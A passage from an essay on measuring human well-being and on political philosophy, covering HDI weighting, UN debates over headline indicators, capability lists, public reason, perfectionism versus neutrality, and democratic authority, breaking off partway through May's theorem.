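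He also thought the new formula valued schooling far too highly. Suppose that adults in the same poor country have had four years of schooling on average and its children can expect nine. One more year of each is worth about $370 on the index, or 37% of income. Economists usually estimate that a year of schooling raises a person's earnings by about 10%. This comparison is less damaging than the one about longevity, because an objective-list theorist can say that learning is worth more than the wages it brings. But the 37% results from the choice of minimums and maximums and the decision to multiply, and UNDP did not choose it for that reason or any other. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion complained that the annual reports had never openly discussed such trade-offs.

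The economist Sudhir Anand had a different complaint, according to *The Value of a Life-Year and the Intuition of Universality*. He thought an extra year of life should have the same value in a rich country as in a poor one. An extra year added the same amount to any country's score under the old formula, but it doesn't under the new one. Even the old formula valued a year equally only in index points. In dollars, a year was still worth fifty times as much in a country with fifty times the income.

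### The case for simple weights

Francisco Rodríguez, who worked on the Human Development Reports, defended the Human Development Index by saying that its trade-offs were irrelevant and that it was incorrect to put a money value on them. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, found this puzzling, since Rodríguez also agreed that the old index was deficient because its trade-offs were constant. Ravallion is right, because if the exchange rate between longevity and income justified replacing the old formula, people may also ask about the exchange rate in the new one.

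A better defence is that the HDI was meant to compete with GDP for attention. Mahbub ul Haq, the Pakistani economist who created it, wanted a single number that was as crude as national income but took more account of the social side of life. Sen, who helped him, was reluctant at first but later accepted that a long table of figures would not have had the same effect. Equal weights are easy to explain and harder to manipulate than elaborate ones, which a government could adjust to improve its own score. For many pairs of countries, the weights don't affect which one ranks higher, because one country is ahead on all three scores.

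Weights can decide the order of countries with similar scores. In UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025), Brunei ranks 60th with a score of 0.837 and Costa Rica 62nd with 0.833. Costa Ricans live five and a half years longer (80.8 years against 75.3), while Brunei's income per person is more than three times as high ($75,827 against $23,417). If health counted for 40% and schooling and income for 30% each, Costa Rica would be ahead. UNDP also ignores any income above $75,000, so the last $827 of Brunei's income per person adds nothing to its score. This cap is a judgement about what money is worth, though many people would find it reasonable.

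### No agreement on a headline number

The UN's expert group called equal weights transparent but "essentially arbitrary". It described three other ways of setting them:

- Analysts can derive weights from the data, for instance by giving most weight to the indicators that vary most closely with the rest. If districts with good clinics also have many cars, cars may get a high weight, though this is no evidence that anybody values them. The group's objection is that such methods keep the value judgements out of sight.
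- Experts, policymakers or the public can discuss priorities and choose weights openly. This makes the judgements explicit, but the result depends on how the organisers put the questions and whose voices they hear.
- Researchers can estimate weights from people's own preferences, by asking them to make trade-offs, watching what they choose or finding out what goes with high life satisfaction. The group notes that such preferences are hard to measure.

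Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2026) used the last method in *For Shorter or Poorer*, asking 20,000 people in seven countries how much time in poverty they would accept in return for a longer life. The average and median answers both implied that people would accept at most about two years in poverty for one more year of life. By this standard, closing businesses during an epidemic would not be worth it if it saved a million years of life but caused three million person-years of poverty. If it caused only one million, the survey would not settle the question, because two years is an upper limit on what people would accept. The countries were all middle- or high-income, so the answers may not hold for the poorest places, where governments face this choice most often.

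One of the two headline numbers the group considered was household income adjusted for inequality. The group left the formula open, but one way is to multiply average income by (1 − G) / (1 − G*), where G is the country's Gini index (0 if everyone has the same income, 1 if one person has it all) and G* is a fixed world reference. If G* is 0.36 and a country's average income is $20,000, its adjusted income is $21,875 with a Gini of 0.30 and about $17,190 with a Gini of 0.45. Measuring inequality by the share of income that goes to the richest 1% could change how countries rank, and the group concedes that choosing a measure means judging how bad inequality is.

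The other option would go on to reduce the income figure for poor health, bad air and other shortfalls, with weights based on people's preferences. It resembles equivalent income, unsurprisingly, since Fleurbaey and Decancq both advised the group. The group thought researchers already had usable estimates of the weights for health, but nobody had yet estimated them for several other goods.

The group's 14 members did not reach consensus on either option or on any other, "despite extensive deliberations". They recommended that others develop a small number of headline figures, perhaps through a scientific committee. According to a United Nations transcript, Lustig told delegates when she presented the report on 7 May 2026 that a dashboard alone can't show whether well-being is improving when its indicators move in different directions. She added that a single companion number to GDP would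 be a powerful summary one day. Bizikova and Adhikari reviewed the published reactions and found that commentators were also divided. Some thought that only a single number could compete with GDP, and others thought that it would defeat the purpose of going beyond GDP.

Governments then took up the question. On 22 June the G77, the main bloc of developing countries, said in its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) that its members were still studying the proposals. It asked how the new measures would support developing countries' efforts to end poverty and grow, what would be done to strengthen their statistical systems so that the indicators did not overburden them, and what role the measures could play in deciding who gets cheap loans and technical help. A week later AOSIS (2026), the alliance of small island states, said governments should assess the experts' report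 and not simply endorse it. It wanted any framework to be voluntary, and noted clear differences among states over both the foundational principles and the technical details.

Spain, which was leading the talks, invited written contributions in July and received more than 160. The resulting Elements Paper went to member states on 4 September. According to the United Nations (2026) summary, contributors were divided in the same way as the experts, with some wanting no headline number, some wanting a few and some wanting a single index. The talks resumed on 10 November, led by Spain and Malaysia, with a plan for detailed discussions leading to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

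More information may not end this disagreement, because states have interests in the answer. If lenders used a headline number to decide who gets cheap loans, a small island with a fairly high income would want vulnerability to storms to count heavily, and a large, poor country might want income to count most. Ann and Ben had the same problem when they voted on the reference level for health. The Elements Paper leaves political direction to member states and technical work to their statistical offices. That division of labour is natural for the UN, but a statistical office that chooses a weight is making a partly political decision.

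### A fixed list or public discussion?

States that reject a headline number still have to agree on which indicators to put on the dashboard. The expert group began with Sen's idea that progress should expand people's capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be. Sen has never given a definitive list of capabilities, though Nussbaum, who developed the idea alongside him, thinks he should.

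Nussbaum's own list, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), has ten entries:

- life;
- bodily health;
- bodily integrity, including safety from assault;
- senses, imagination and thought;
- emotions;
- practical reason, or being able to plan one's own life;
- affiliation with other people;
- living with concern for animals and nature;
- play;
- control over one's political and material environment.

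Nussbaum argues that a just government must bring every citizen up to a minimum level of each capability on her list. A large amount of one cannot make up for a shortage of another, so a state may not offer people higher incomes in place of the vote. An index cannot represent this view if it lets a country's high score on one capability offset a low score on another. Nussbaum describes the list in general terms so that each country can fill in the details, and says it remains open to revision.

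Her main argument for a list is that "capability" by itself doesn't distinguish good freedoms from bad or trivial ones. A factory owner's freedom to pollute is also a capability. She thinks that a theory of justice has to take a stand on which capabilities matter, and that leaving that choice to local discussion is risky where women or minorities have no real part in it. The malnourished women of Andhra Pradesh, who had not thought of their lack of clean water as an injustice, might not have put clean water on a list.

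Sen replied in 2004 that he objected to a single fixed list "chosen by theorists without any general social discussion or public reasoning", not to lists in general. He had used a very short one for the HDI. One reason he gave was that the right list depends on its purpose, so a list for measuring extreme poverty may leave out play. Another was that circumstances change. When India became independent in 1947, it made sense to concentrate on basic schooling and health, and not to worry much about whether everyone could communicate across the country. The internet has since made that ability much more important. (The UN dashboard now has an indicator of computer skills.) He also thinks that people come to understand which items they value, and how much weight to give each, partly by discussing them.

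The philosopher Alison Jaggar criticised Nussbaum in 2006 for keeping the final say over her list. Nussbaum had talked to poor women in India and revised the list in response to criticism, but she decided which criticisms to accept. This is a good objection to using the list as an official standard, even if everything on the list is right, because being right about the good does not give a philosopher the authority to set policy. Sen's proposal, however, leaves open who should take part in the discussion and when it has gone on long enough to act, and a ministry with a deadline for publishing its indicators has to settle both.

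The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns suggested a useful rule for whoever draws up the list. They should first write down everything they think matters, then make a shorter list of what they can measure or get others to accept, and explain the difference. The UN group did part of this by marking the areas that don't yet have good indicators. It didn't explain, as the rule requires, why taking part in a society's decisions was on its list of possible indicators in November 2025 but not on its dashboard the following May.

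### Asking poor people

In the 1990s the World Bank tried to find out which dimensions of life poor people themselves would choose. For *Voices of the Poor*, Deepa Narayan and her colleagues reviewed earlier studies of about 40,000 people in 50 countries. In 1999 they organised discussions with about 20,000 more in 23 countries. Local researchers met small groups of villagers or slum dwellers and asked them to describe a good life and a bad one in their own words.

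Enough food, a place to live and health came up everywhere. People also talked about being able to marry off and settle their children, living without shame, having peace of mind and being free to choose and act. Many described the police as a danger rather than a protection, which an expert working only from crime statistics could easily miss.

The researchers then sorted people's answers into five main categories: material well-being, bodily well-being, social well-being, security, and freedom of choice and action. Other researchers might have chosen different categories, and the World Bank decided which quotations to publish. Still, people could mention anything they liked, which is an advantage over asking them to comment on a draft. The method provides no weights, because a group that mentions both food and dignity hasn't said how much of one it would give up for the other.

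A later study, the Individual Deprivation Measure, also asked people to rank the dimensions. It involved about 3,000 people at 18 sites in Angola, Fiji, Indonesia, Malawi, Mozambique and the Philippines. Its final list of 15 dimensions included time use, family planning and having a voice in the community, none of which are in the HDI. The researchers still made the final selection, taking the rankings into account.

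### Asking a whole country

In November 2010 the British prime minister, David Cameron, asked the Office for National Statistics to measure the nation's well-being. The statisticians began by asking the public what mattered to them. Over five months they held 175 events and received about 34,000 responses, online and on paper. The most common answers included health, relationships with family and friends, work and the environment. The office then proposed a set of domains, consulted again and settled on ten, with about forty measures in total.

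The respondents chose to take part, so the results can't show what proportion of British people would put health first. But the consultation did affect the framework, and the office has kept revising it. After the pandemic, according to the United Nations, the office paid more attention to inequality, including the gender pay gap and unpaid care, and there are now 59 indicators.

The office has never combined them into a single index, so it has not had to weight them. But the government still needs weights when it decides how to spend money. Treasury guidance from 2021 suggests that officials can value one extra point of life satisfaction (on a scale from 0 to 10), for one person for one year, at about £13,000. If the district's clinic raised the satisfaction of forty patients by two points each, it would be worth 40 × 2 × £13,000 = £1.04 million a year. If the park raised four thousand walkers'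 satisfaction by a twentieth of a point each, it would be worth £2.6 million a year. The Treasury based the £13,000 on economists' estimates of what people would pay for health or gain from income. The 34,000 people who responded in 2011 did not say that life satisfaction should stand in for everything they mentioned, or that officials should add it up across people.

New Zealand gave its framework a more prominent place in the budget. Its Treasury began work on the Living Standards Framework in 2011, drawing heavily on research by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. When it published a dashboard in 2018, critics said it neglected children and Māori ideas of well-being, and the Treasury revised it in 2021. Jacinda Ardern's Labour-led government presented a "Wellbeing Budget" in 2019, with mental health and child well-being among its priorities. A 2020 law required each government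 to state its well-being objectives at budget time, but let it choose them.

The National-led coalition that took office in 2023 stopped calling its budgets well-being budgets. The stated purpose of local councils has also changed with the government. A Labour-led government added the promotion of social, economic, environmental and cultural well-being in 2002, a National-led government removed it in 2012, Labour restored it in 2019, and the new coalition introduced a bill in 2025 to remove it again.

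New Zealand's well-being budgets are a poor example of such measures lasting once they are part of ordinary government, though the UN's expert group cites them as evidence of this. The reversals there are not necessarily a failure, since voters who elect a new government may want new priorities. But a measure of progress is also supposed to help voters judge the government, and it can't do that well if each government picks its own.

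### Asking people who receive aid

Voters can remove a government whose priorities they dislike, but people who receive foreign aid usually have no such power over the donors. GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities, compares programmes that prevent children from dying of malaria with programmes that give cash to very poor families. To do this, it needs a "moral weight" for saving a life relative to raising someone's income, and for years it relied on the median view of its own staff.

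In 2019 GiveWell paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey about 2,000 people on low incomes in Ghana and Kenya. In one exercise, people said how much they would pay to reduce their own or their child's risk of dying. In another, they chose between a programme that would save lives in their community and one that would give $1,000 each to a number of families. They placed a much higher value on saving lives relative to money than GiveWell had assumed, and valued saving young children more than saving adults. In the second exercise, more than a third chose to save a life however many families the interviewers offered to help instead.

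Those last answers are hard to turn into a weight. Someone who would never accept money in place of a life may believe the two are incomparable, as Raz said about companionship, or may just think it indecent to name a price. Questions about small risks of death are also hard for anyone to answer, and people may say they would pay more than they could afford. The answers also seem to conflict with those that Decerf and colleagues got, although choosing how long to be poor oneself is a different question from deciding whether a neighbour's child should live.

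In its 2020 weights, GiveWell counted a survey of its donors for 60%, the survey of recipients in Ghana and Kenya for 30% and the views of its staff for 10%. Donors can reasonably say it is their money, much as taxpayers do when a health service uses the public's valuations of illness instead of patients'. That gives donors a claim to decide which good causes to support, but it is a much weaker reason to give their opinions twice the weight of the recipients' on how a Kenyan family should value more income against a lower risk of losing a child.

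## May a government promote a disputed idea of the good life?

GiveWell's donors choose to give their own money, but taxes are compulsory. When a council acts on a view of what improves people's lives, residents who reject that view still have to pay for it and obey the resulting rules. Perfectionists think the state may promote ways of life because they are good, even where citizens dispute that they are. Defenders of neutrality think the state should not justify its policies by a disputed conception of the good. People on both sides can believe that some lives are better than others, and even agree about which.

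### Rawls's argument

Rawls began by asking why free people keep disagreeing about religion and the good life. Prejudice and self-interest explain some of the disagreement, but he thought much of it would remain without them. He called the remaining causes the burdens of judgement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* lists them. Evidence is often complex and conflicting. People who agree on which considerations matter may weigh them differently. Concepts are vague, and people's whole experience of life affects how they apply them. There are often good reasons on both sides, and no set of institutions has room for every value. A person can accept all this and still think there is a truth about the good life and that they know it.

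In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (2001) argues that only the oppressive use of state power could unite a society around one doctrine of the good life, whether a liberal philosophy or the Christianity of Aquinas or Luther. He adds that people can leave a church, but they enter a political society by birth and normally leave it only by death. The state backs its laws with force, and in a democracy that force belongs to all citizens equally. A majority that writes its religion into the constitution is therefore using power that partly belongs to dissenters against them.

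Rawls concluded that citizens should settle the basic questions of politics by public reason, which means using reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. An argument that everyone can understand may still fail this standard. *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (Rawls, 1997) gives the example of Michael Servetus, whom Geneva burned for heresy in 1553. Servetus could understand why Calvin wanted to burn him, but nobody could expect him, as a free and equal citizen, to accept Calvin's reasons. Public reason also excludes secular doctrines such as Bentham's, because the claim that only pleasure matters is as open to dispute as the claim that only salvation matters.

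Rawls calls people "reasonable" if they propose fair terms of cooperation, keep to them if others do, and accept the burdens of judgement. A racist's refusal to accept a law against discrimination therefore doesn't count against the law. Raz objected that if almost everyone counts as reasonable, some reasonable people may reject good laws, but if only people with sound views about justice count, "acceptable to all reasonable people" comes close to meaning "correct", and the idea of acceptance adds little.

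A believer may also object that if sinners go to hell, leaving hell out of politics will produce bad laws. Rawls thinks it would be unreasonable to enforce even a true doctrine on citizens who can reasonably reject it. Defenders of public reason compare this to the rule that a court can't force someone to testify against their spouse. Courts want the truth, but they give up this evidence to protect marriage. Excluding a truth can therefore be sensible, though a believer may reply that more is at stake in damnation than in a trial.

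Rawls applied the argument only to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, such as the right to vote, religious freedom and the distribution of income. He thought people may vote according to their own ideals on other matters, including funding for museums and the arts. So his theory would let residents choose the park because they think time outdoors is part of a good life, unless choosing it left some of them without basic health care. Quong applies the requirement to all laws. He and other critics see no good reason to let citizens impose their ideals on one another in small matters if they may not do so in large ones.

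### Respect and fairness

Citizens may share political power and disagree reasonably, but it takes a further moral premise to show that they must justify its use to one another. In *The Moral Basis of Political Liberalism*, Larmore (1999) identifies this premise as respect for persons. People can think and act for reasons, so someone who gets them to obey by threats alone treats them as objects of coercion. Respecting a person means making sure that political principles are "as justifiable to that person as they presumably are to us".

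The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* sets out the reply that respecting people is different from respecting their opinions, because people can change their minds. A minister who says openly why she thinks music enriches a life appeals to citizens' ability to judge reasons, as Larmore wanted. Nussbaum answers that some doctrines are so deeply part of a person's search for meaning that when a government denigrates them, it suggests that the person is worth less than other citizens. This is persuasive about religion, but much less so about a preference for television over concerts, which few people would regard as part of who they are.

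Quong relies on justice instead. He argues that if society is a fair system of cooperation between free and equal people, its rules must be ones that each person could accept from a shared point of view. A rule that depends on a disputed doctrine is then unfair to those who reject the doctrine. This argument covers cases that Larmore's misses because they involve little or no coercion, such as which marriages the state recognises or how it spends lottery proceeds. But perfectionists deny that a law based on a true doctrine is unfair just because some reasonable people reject that doctrine. Larmore's and Quong's arguments for neutrality each start from a moral claim that perfectionists dispute.

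### Neutral reasons and unequal effects

No government could have the same effect on every way of life. If a state protects religious freedom, sects that depend on keeping their members ignorant of other faiths will shrink, and if it builds good roads, remote villages will change. Most defenders of neutrality therefore ask only for neutral justification, meaning that the case for a law should not rely on the claim that some disputed way of life is superior. Maryland's Sunday closing law was upheld because it provided a common day of rest, which is a neutral justification, although the law was harder on Jewish shopkeepers than on Christian ones.

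The example also shows how weak this standard may be. A government might promote one church because a shared religion keeps the peace. Peace is a neutral goal, but few people would call the policy neutral. Alan Patten and Matthew Kramer have objected to neutral justification on these grounds. Its defenders can add a second condition, that the state must not pursue neutral goals by deliberately promoting one conception of the good over others. The amended rule would forbid this policy but still allow a day of rest that fell on Sunday only because most people wanted it then.

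### The case for perfectionism

Raz argued that a neutral state would neglect the freedom that liberals care about. He thought that people in modern societies need autonomy to live well, meaning that they must largely shape their lives through their own choices. In one of his examples, a man falls into a pit with enough food to survive. Nobody gives him orders, but he can decide only when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. He would need a range of options to be autonomous, and Raz thought they must be good ones, because autonomy adds to a life only when people use it to pursue something worthwhile.

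Many good options exist only because other people sustain them. Nobody can play in an orchestra alone, or do research without laboratories and colleagues. Raz thought strict neutrality would threaten the survival of "many cherished aspects of our culture". This is partly a prediction, and it may be wrong about activities that attract customers or rich donors. But if an option would disappear without public money, a government that cares about autonomy has some reason to pay for it.

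Perfectionism has a reputation for authoritarianism, because a ruler who knows what is good for people might force it on them. Hurka (2021), in *Perfectionism*, answers that whether it is authoritarian depends on what the perfectionist thinks is good. Perfectionists who count self-direction as a good have a reason of their own to protect liberty. Raz allowed coercion only to prevent harm, including harm to oneself, and Hurka has called coercion a clumsy way to promote the good. Both prefer methods such as subsidies and education. The philosopher Steven Wall adds a restricted principle of neutrality for pluralists, under which the state should not favour either of two good ways of life when reason can't rank them. A pluralist council could therefore be neutral between music and sport while discouraging something it considered worthless.

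Nobody has to buy a ticket to a subsidised theatre, but residents can't refuse to pay the tax that supports it. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* accepts that such policies involve indirect coercion and argues that it is morally justifiable. Perfectionists can point out that pacifists also have to pay for the army. Defenders of neutrality will reply that the government can offer the pacifist a public reason, the safety of citizens, and needs a similar reason for the resident who hates theatre. The disagreement is therefore more about the state's reasons for using force than about how much force it uses.

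Jeremy Waldron has a different objection to subsidies. A subsidy makes a play cheaper but no better, so people who go because of the price aren't choosing on the merits. George Sher replies that governments can't help influencing choices, since almost everything they do changes what things cost, and that influencing choices on purpose doesn't reduce anyone's autonomy further. Dworkin thought the purpose did matter. He accepted that people can't escape the influence of their culture, but thought this influence should come from the separate choices of millions of people and not from majorities that set out to shape everyone else. Quong adds that a state that steers citizens towards better lives treats them as if they could not manage their own. Perfectionists have a good reply to Quong, which is that a state that enforces a disputed view of justice also assumes some citizens are mistaken, yet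 few people think it treats them like children. Dworkin's worry is harder to answer, because a government has far more power over a culture than any one citizen.

### The arts, schools and gambling

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), before he relaxed his view, Rawls said that the state could not subsidise opera and theatre on the ground that they were valuable in themselves. A state could instead point to the visitors and trade that a theatre can bring, or to Dworkin's argument that public money could help pass on a rich and varied culture, which would give later generations more to choose from. However, calling a culture "rich" is partly a judgment of its worth, since few people would want to pay to preserve a culture whose variety consisted of ten thousand kinds of advertising jingle.

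Neutral reasons also give little guidance about which applicants to fund. A panel can judge one string quartet better than another without ranking chamber music above football, but at some point it has to divide the budget between music and football. Perfectionists can say openly that they are judging what is worth doing. Some support great art because it is excellent, whether or not it improves anyone's life, so they aren't being paternalist. Rawls worried that public support for favoured activities might damage the self-respect of people who cared about other activities. Kramer has replied that people who never attend a concert may still be proud of what their society achieves.

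The practical danger is that politicians will decide what counts as excellence. In May 2025, the US National Endowment for the Arts cancelled many grants and told recipients that it would now favour projects reflecting the national heritage prioritised by the president. This is evidence against trusting governments to judge excellence, but it doesn't show that doing so is illegitimate. A perfectionist could respond by giving the money to an independent council, and a defender of neutrality by giving residents vouchers.

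Compulsory schooling is a harder case for neutrality, since schools do coerce, and they shape the people who will later judge the policy. Rawls wanted schools to teach children their rights, including the fact that leaving their religion is not a crime, and to prepare them to support themselves and cooperate with others. He did not want the state to teach that an independent, self-examining life is best. But he admitted that the first kind of education might in practice lead to the second, and thought that parents who regretted this might have to accept it. His neutral justification therefore supports a policy whose effects are not neutral. Raz could defend much the same lessons on the grounds that children need autonomy to live well.

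The two views differ over what parents may refuse. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. A follower of Rawls could accept this if the children already knew their rights and could earn a living, while a follower of Raz would ask whether they had enough good options outside the community. In 2025, in *Mahmoud v. Taylor*, the court sided with religious parents in Maryland who wanted to withdraw young children from lessons using storybooks with gay and transgender characters. The dissenting judges thought that children learn to live in a diverse society partly by meeting ideas their parents reject. This argument and the parents' claim to religious freedom are both public reasons, but public reason alone doesn't settle which is stronger.

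A government can justify much of its regulation of gambling on neutral grounds, such as addiction, debt and the damage to gamblers' families, without taking a view on whether gambling is a worthwhile way to spend an evening. In November 2025 the British government announced that the tax on online casino games would rise from 21% to 40% in April 2026. It justified singling out these games by the harm they do, and left the tax on bets on British horse races unchanged.

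Suppose someone spends £20 of spare money a week on slot machines, enjoys it and harms nobody. A defender of neutrality has no reason to discourage this except as a side effect of protecting others. A perfectionist can say that the machines are a poor use of a life and that making them more expensive removes nothing of value. That argument requires the perfectionist to be right about the machines and to distinguish them from a weekly game of bingo, which players may attend mainly to see their friends. A tax that reflects this distinction is hard to design, so the council has a reason to fund better places to meet before taxing the ones it considers worse.

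### Is justice any less disputed than the good?

People who reason carefully also disagree about how much the rich should pay in tax and when abortion is wrong. The burdens of judgement explain these disagreements just as well as they explain disagreements about God. Nagel, in *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy*, observes that political opponents differ both over what is good and bad in human life and over what kind of equal respect people owe one another. If reasonable disagreement is a reason not to enforce a view of the good, it seems to be an equally strong reason not to enforce a view of justice, and a state that enforced neither could do very little. Philosophers call this the asymmetry objection.

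In a 1994 review of John Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, Michael Sandel used American history to question whether a government can stay neutral in a moral dispute. In 1858 Stephen Douglas argued that national policy should take no side on slavery because Americans disagreed about its morality. Abraham Lincoln replied that this made sense only if slavery was not wrong. Rawls can answer that slavery denies people's freedom and equality, so nobody could justify it by public reason. But in 1858 many Americans did not accept that black people were free and equal citizens, and the law did not treat them as such, so anyone who insisted that they were had to take a side in the moral dispute.

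Quong's reply to the asymmetry objection depends on whether the people who disagree share basic premises. In a justificatory disagreement, they share such premises but draw different conclusions from them. Suppose one resident thinks that a church school may restrict hiring to teachers of its own faith, because religious freedom matters, and another thinks it may not, because everyone should have a fair chance of a job. Each accepts that the other's reason is good, but they disagree about which matters more. In a foundational disagreement, people share no such premises, as when a believer says that the purpose of life is to serve God and an atheist says that there is no God.

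Quong argues that reasonable citizens can disagree about justice only in the justificatory way, since by definition they all accept that citizens are free and equal and that society should be fair. They often disagree about the good in the foundational way. So when the council rules on the school, it can give the losing side a reason they accept as a reason, even if they would have weighed it differently. It could not do this if it closed the school on the grounds that there is no God.

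One reply is that Quong gets this result from his definition of "reasonable". A libertarian who thinks taxing earnings is like forced labour and a socialist who thinks nobody deserves their talents may share few premises about economic justice. If Quong calls one of them unreasonable, he excludes a thoughtful person. If he calls both reasonable, their shared belief in freedom and equality may be too general to count as common ground.

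Disagreements about the good can also be justificatory. Surveys by Benjamin and his colleagues found that people all valued health, family and money but differed greatly over how much. Residents who argue about the clinic and the school mostly agree that health and learning are good, so each side can give the other a reason it recognises. Quong can reply that reasonable people need not share such goods, since an ascetic might care little for health and still treat everyone fairly. That is possible, but then the asymmetry depends either on who lives in the district or on a decision to define reasonable people only by their views about justice. Collis Tahzib instead defines reasonable citizens as also sharing some ideals of human flourishing, and defends a perfectionism addressed to them.

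I find that Quong's distinction works better as a line between shallow and deep disagreements than as a line between justice and the good.

### Does public reason pass its own test?

Many philosophers have rejected the principle that political power must be justifiable to all reasonable people, and some, such as Raz and Wall, seem reasonable by ordinary standards. If the principle applies to itself, their rejection appears to defeat it. If it doesn't, its defenders need to explain why their own moral view is exempt.

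Sameer Bajaj defends an exemption because the principle restricts coercion, and stating such a restriction coerces nobody. But this assumes that only the use of power needs a justification. If the principle stops a government from passing a law that would have helped people, those people may also want a justification, and might reasonably reject the one they are given.

David Estlund accepts that the principle applies to itself and argues that it can pass its own test. The people whose acceptance counts, whom he calls "qualified", must include only people who accept the principle. Estlund recognises that this makes the test too easy to pass. A principle that made Albert the sole moral authority would also pass if only Albert's acceptance counted and he accepted it. The right principle must therefore differ from Albert's in something other than its supporters' acceptance. Estlund concludes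 that defenders of public reason have to claim that their principle is true. Rawls had tried to claim only that it was reasonable.

This removes the contradiction only if it is true that Raz and Wall's rejection of the principle doesn't count, which they deny. Larmore accepts something similar in *Respect for Persons* (2005), where he writes that political liberalism must have a moral grounding of its own. Public reason then resembles perfectionism more than Rawls hoped, because its supporters also ask the state to act on a moral truth that some thoughtful people reject. Supporters can still say that their truth is about how to treat people who disagree, and that it leaves those people free to live by most of what they believe.

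### The same rule for different reasons

Unlike the accounts discussed so far, Gerald Gaus's does not require public reasons to be reasons that citizens share. Two people can trade apples for bananas, each for their own reasons, and both gain. In the same way, a Catholic might support a law against gambling advertisements because greed is a sin, and an atheist because the advertisements mislead people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* gives a principle that covers both views, on which a law is justified if and only if every person i subject to it has a good enough reason, Rᵢ, to support it. Consensus accounts require the Rᵢ to be reasons that everyone can share, while convergence accounts such as Gaus's allow them to differ from person to person.

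Rawls used both ideas. He wanted citizens to argue about basic questions from shared political values, and hoped each would also find support for those values in their own religion or philosophy. He called that second agreement an overlapping consensus. Convergence theorists keep the second part but drop the demand for shared reasons, so religious citizens no longer have to translate their convictions into secular terms. *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism* suggests this could make the theory more attractive to its religious critics.

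They don't accept every reason. Many require that others be able to see a person's reason as justified by that person's own standards, even if they don't share those standards. The atheist can see how the Catholic gets from Scripture to a view about greed, but need not take seriously someone who wants the law because of a plain mistake in arithmetic. Gaus also goes by what people would conclude after a respectable amount of good reasoning, not by what they say now.

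Quong objects that convergence requires the atheist to believe that the Catholic is justified, which depends on a disputed theory of justification. He also thinks convergence invites insincerity, since citizens could offer one another arguments they don't believe. A convergence theorist can reply that it isn't insincere to say "I don't share your faith, but it seems to support this law too". Mongin's bridge raises a different worry, because the people who all wanted it made predictions that couldn't all be right. Convergence is safest when people have different values but make the same predictions, as they might about the advertisements.

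The two accounts also differ in which laws they allow. Gaus treats having no law as the starting point, and a law has to be better than that for everyone. Suppose that three residents rank a ban on gambling, a limit on stakes and no law:

- Ana: ban, limit, no law
- Ben: limit, no law, ban
- Cleo: limit, ban, no law

The ban fails because Ben would rather have no law, but the limit passes because all three prefer it to no law. If Dev moves to the district and has sufficient reason to prefer no law to either measure, neither passes. On a consensus account, the limit could still pass despite Dev's objection, because he can recognise the prevention of addiction as a relevant reason even if he thinks freedom matters more.

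Critics say that Gaus's approach would justify very few laws. He replied that on most important matters people would be so much worse off without any rule that they would accept one they didn't much like. This is plausible for property and violence, where having no rules would be terrible, but not for a theatre. Gaus also wanted to judge laws separately unless they strongly affect one another, so he would not let the council win over the boxing fans by offering a theatre and a gym as a package. A single resident with sufficient reason to object to either one could then block it.

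Andrew Lister questions Gaus's starting point of no law. If policies instead continued until everyone had reason to prefer a change, and the council already funded a theatre, the same objector could no longer stop the funding, and a single theatregoer could protect it. Gaus starts from no law because he thinks coercion needs a justification and leaving people alone does not. Someone who thinks the state must also justify to people the help it withholds would choose a different starting point, and could reach the opposite decision about the theatre without any change in the residents' rankings.

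## What makes a collective decision binding on those who reject its values?

A council still has to choose when it can't justify its choice to everyone. Suppose it votes for the clinic, and residents who wanted the school ask why they should pay for it. It isn't enough to reply that the clinic will do more good, even if it will. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that knowing what should be done gives someone the right to issue orders. A surgeon may know exactly what a patient needs, but gets the right to operate mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so any authority it has over them must come from how fairly it makes decisions, how good those decisions tend to be, or something that can stand in for consent.

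### Fairness to the losers

In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) imagines a citizen who thinks a new law is wrong. She asks why these few hundred legislators got to decide, and why they didn't give more weight to the views of those who agreed with her. In a democracy, the answer to the first question is that she had the same vote as everyone else in choosing the legislators. The answer to the second is that majority voting gives each person the greatest say compatible with an equal say for everyone else. She can accept both answers and still think the law is wrong.

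Thomas Christiano argues that people must also be able to see that they are equals. People are biased and often mistaken about one another's interests, so a ruler who tried to advance everyone's interests equally could not show them that he had succeeded. But everyone can see that they have an equal vote. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* explains, Christiano infers that someone who refuses to pay a tax because she thinks it unjust is claiming a greater right than her fellow citizens to decide how they all live.

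Estlund (2000), in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, challenges this view by pointing out that tossing a coin between the clinic and the school would also treat every resident equally, yet nobody thinks it a good way to make laws. Waldron answers that majority voting gives each person a better chance of deciding the outcome. Among 101 people who vote at random, each has about an 8% chance of casting the deciding vote, compared with about 1% if the council draws a single ballot from a hat. But Estlund doubts that fairness requires a higher chance if everyone's chance is equal. He thinks we want people's opinions to count because we expect them to be better than a random choice.

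That argument is convincing for questions of fact and justice, but less so for questions about how residents want to live. The council can defer to residents' wishes without considering them experts, whereas a coin toss would ignore those wishes.

Estlund also objects that people disagree reasonably about fairness itself. If such disagreement stops the council from relying on a theory of justice, it should also stop the council from relying on Waldron's theory of voting. Like defenders of public reason, Waldron has to claim that his own basic principle is beyond reasonable objection.

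### May's theorem

When there are only two options, the claim that majority voting is the fair method has a mathematical basis. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered all the rules that could turn individual votes into a group decision. In the notation of Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, Dᵢ is 1 if person i prefers x to y, −1 if i prefers y to x, and 0 if i is indifferent. D records the group's decision in the same way. May set four conditions:

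- Decisiveness: every combination of votes gives exactly one result, which may be a tie.
- Equality: if two people swap votes, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if everyone's preference is reversed, so is the result.
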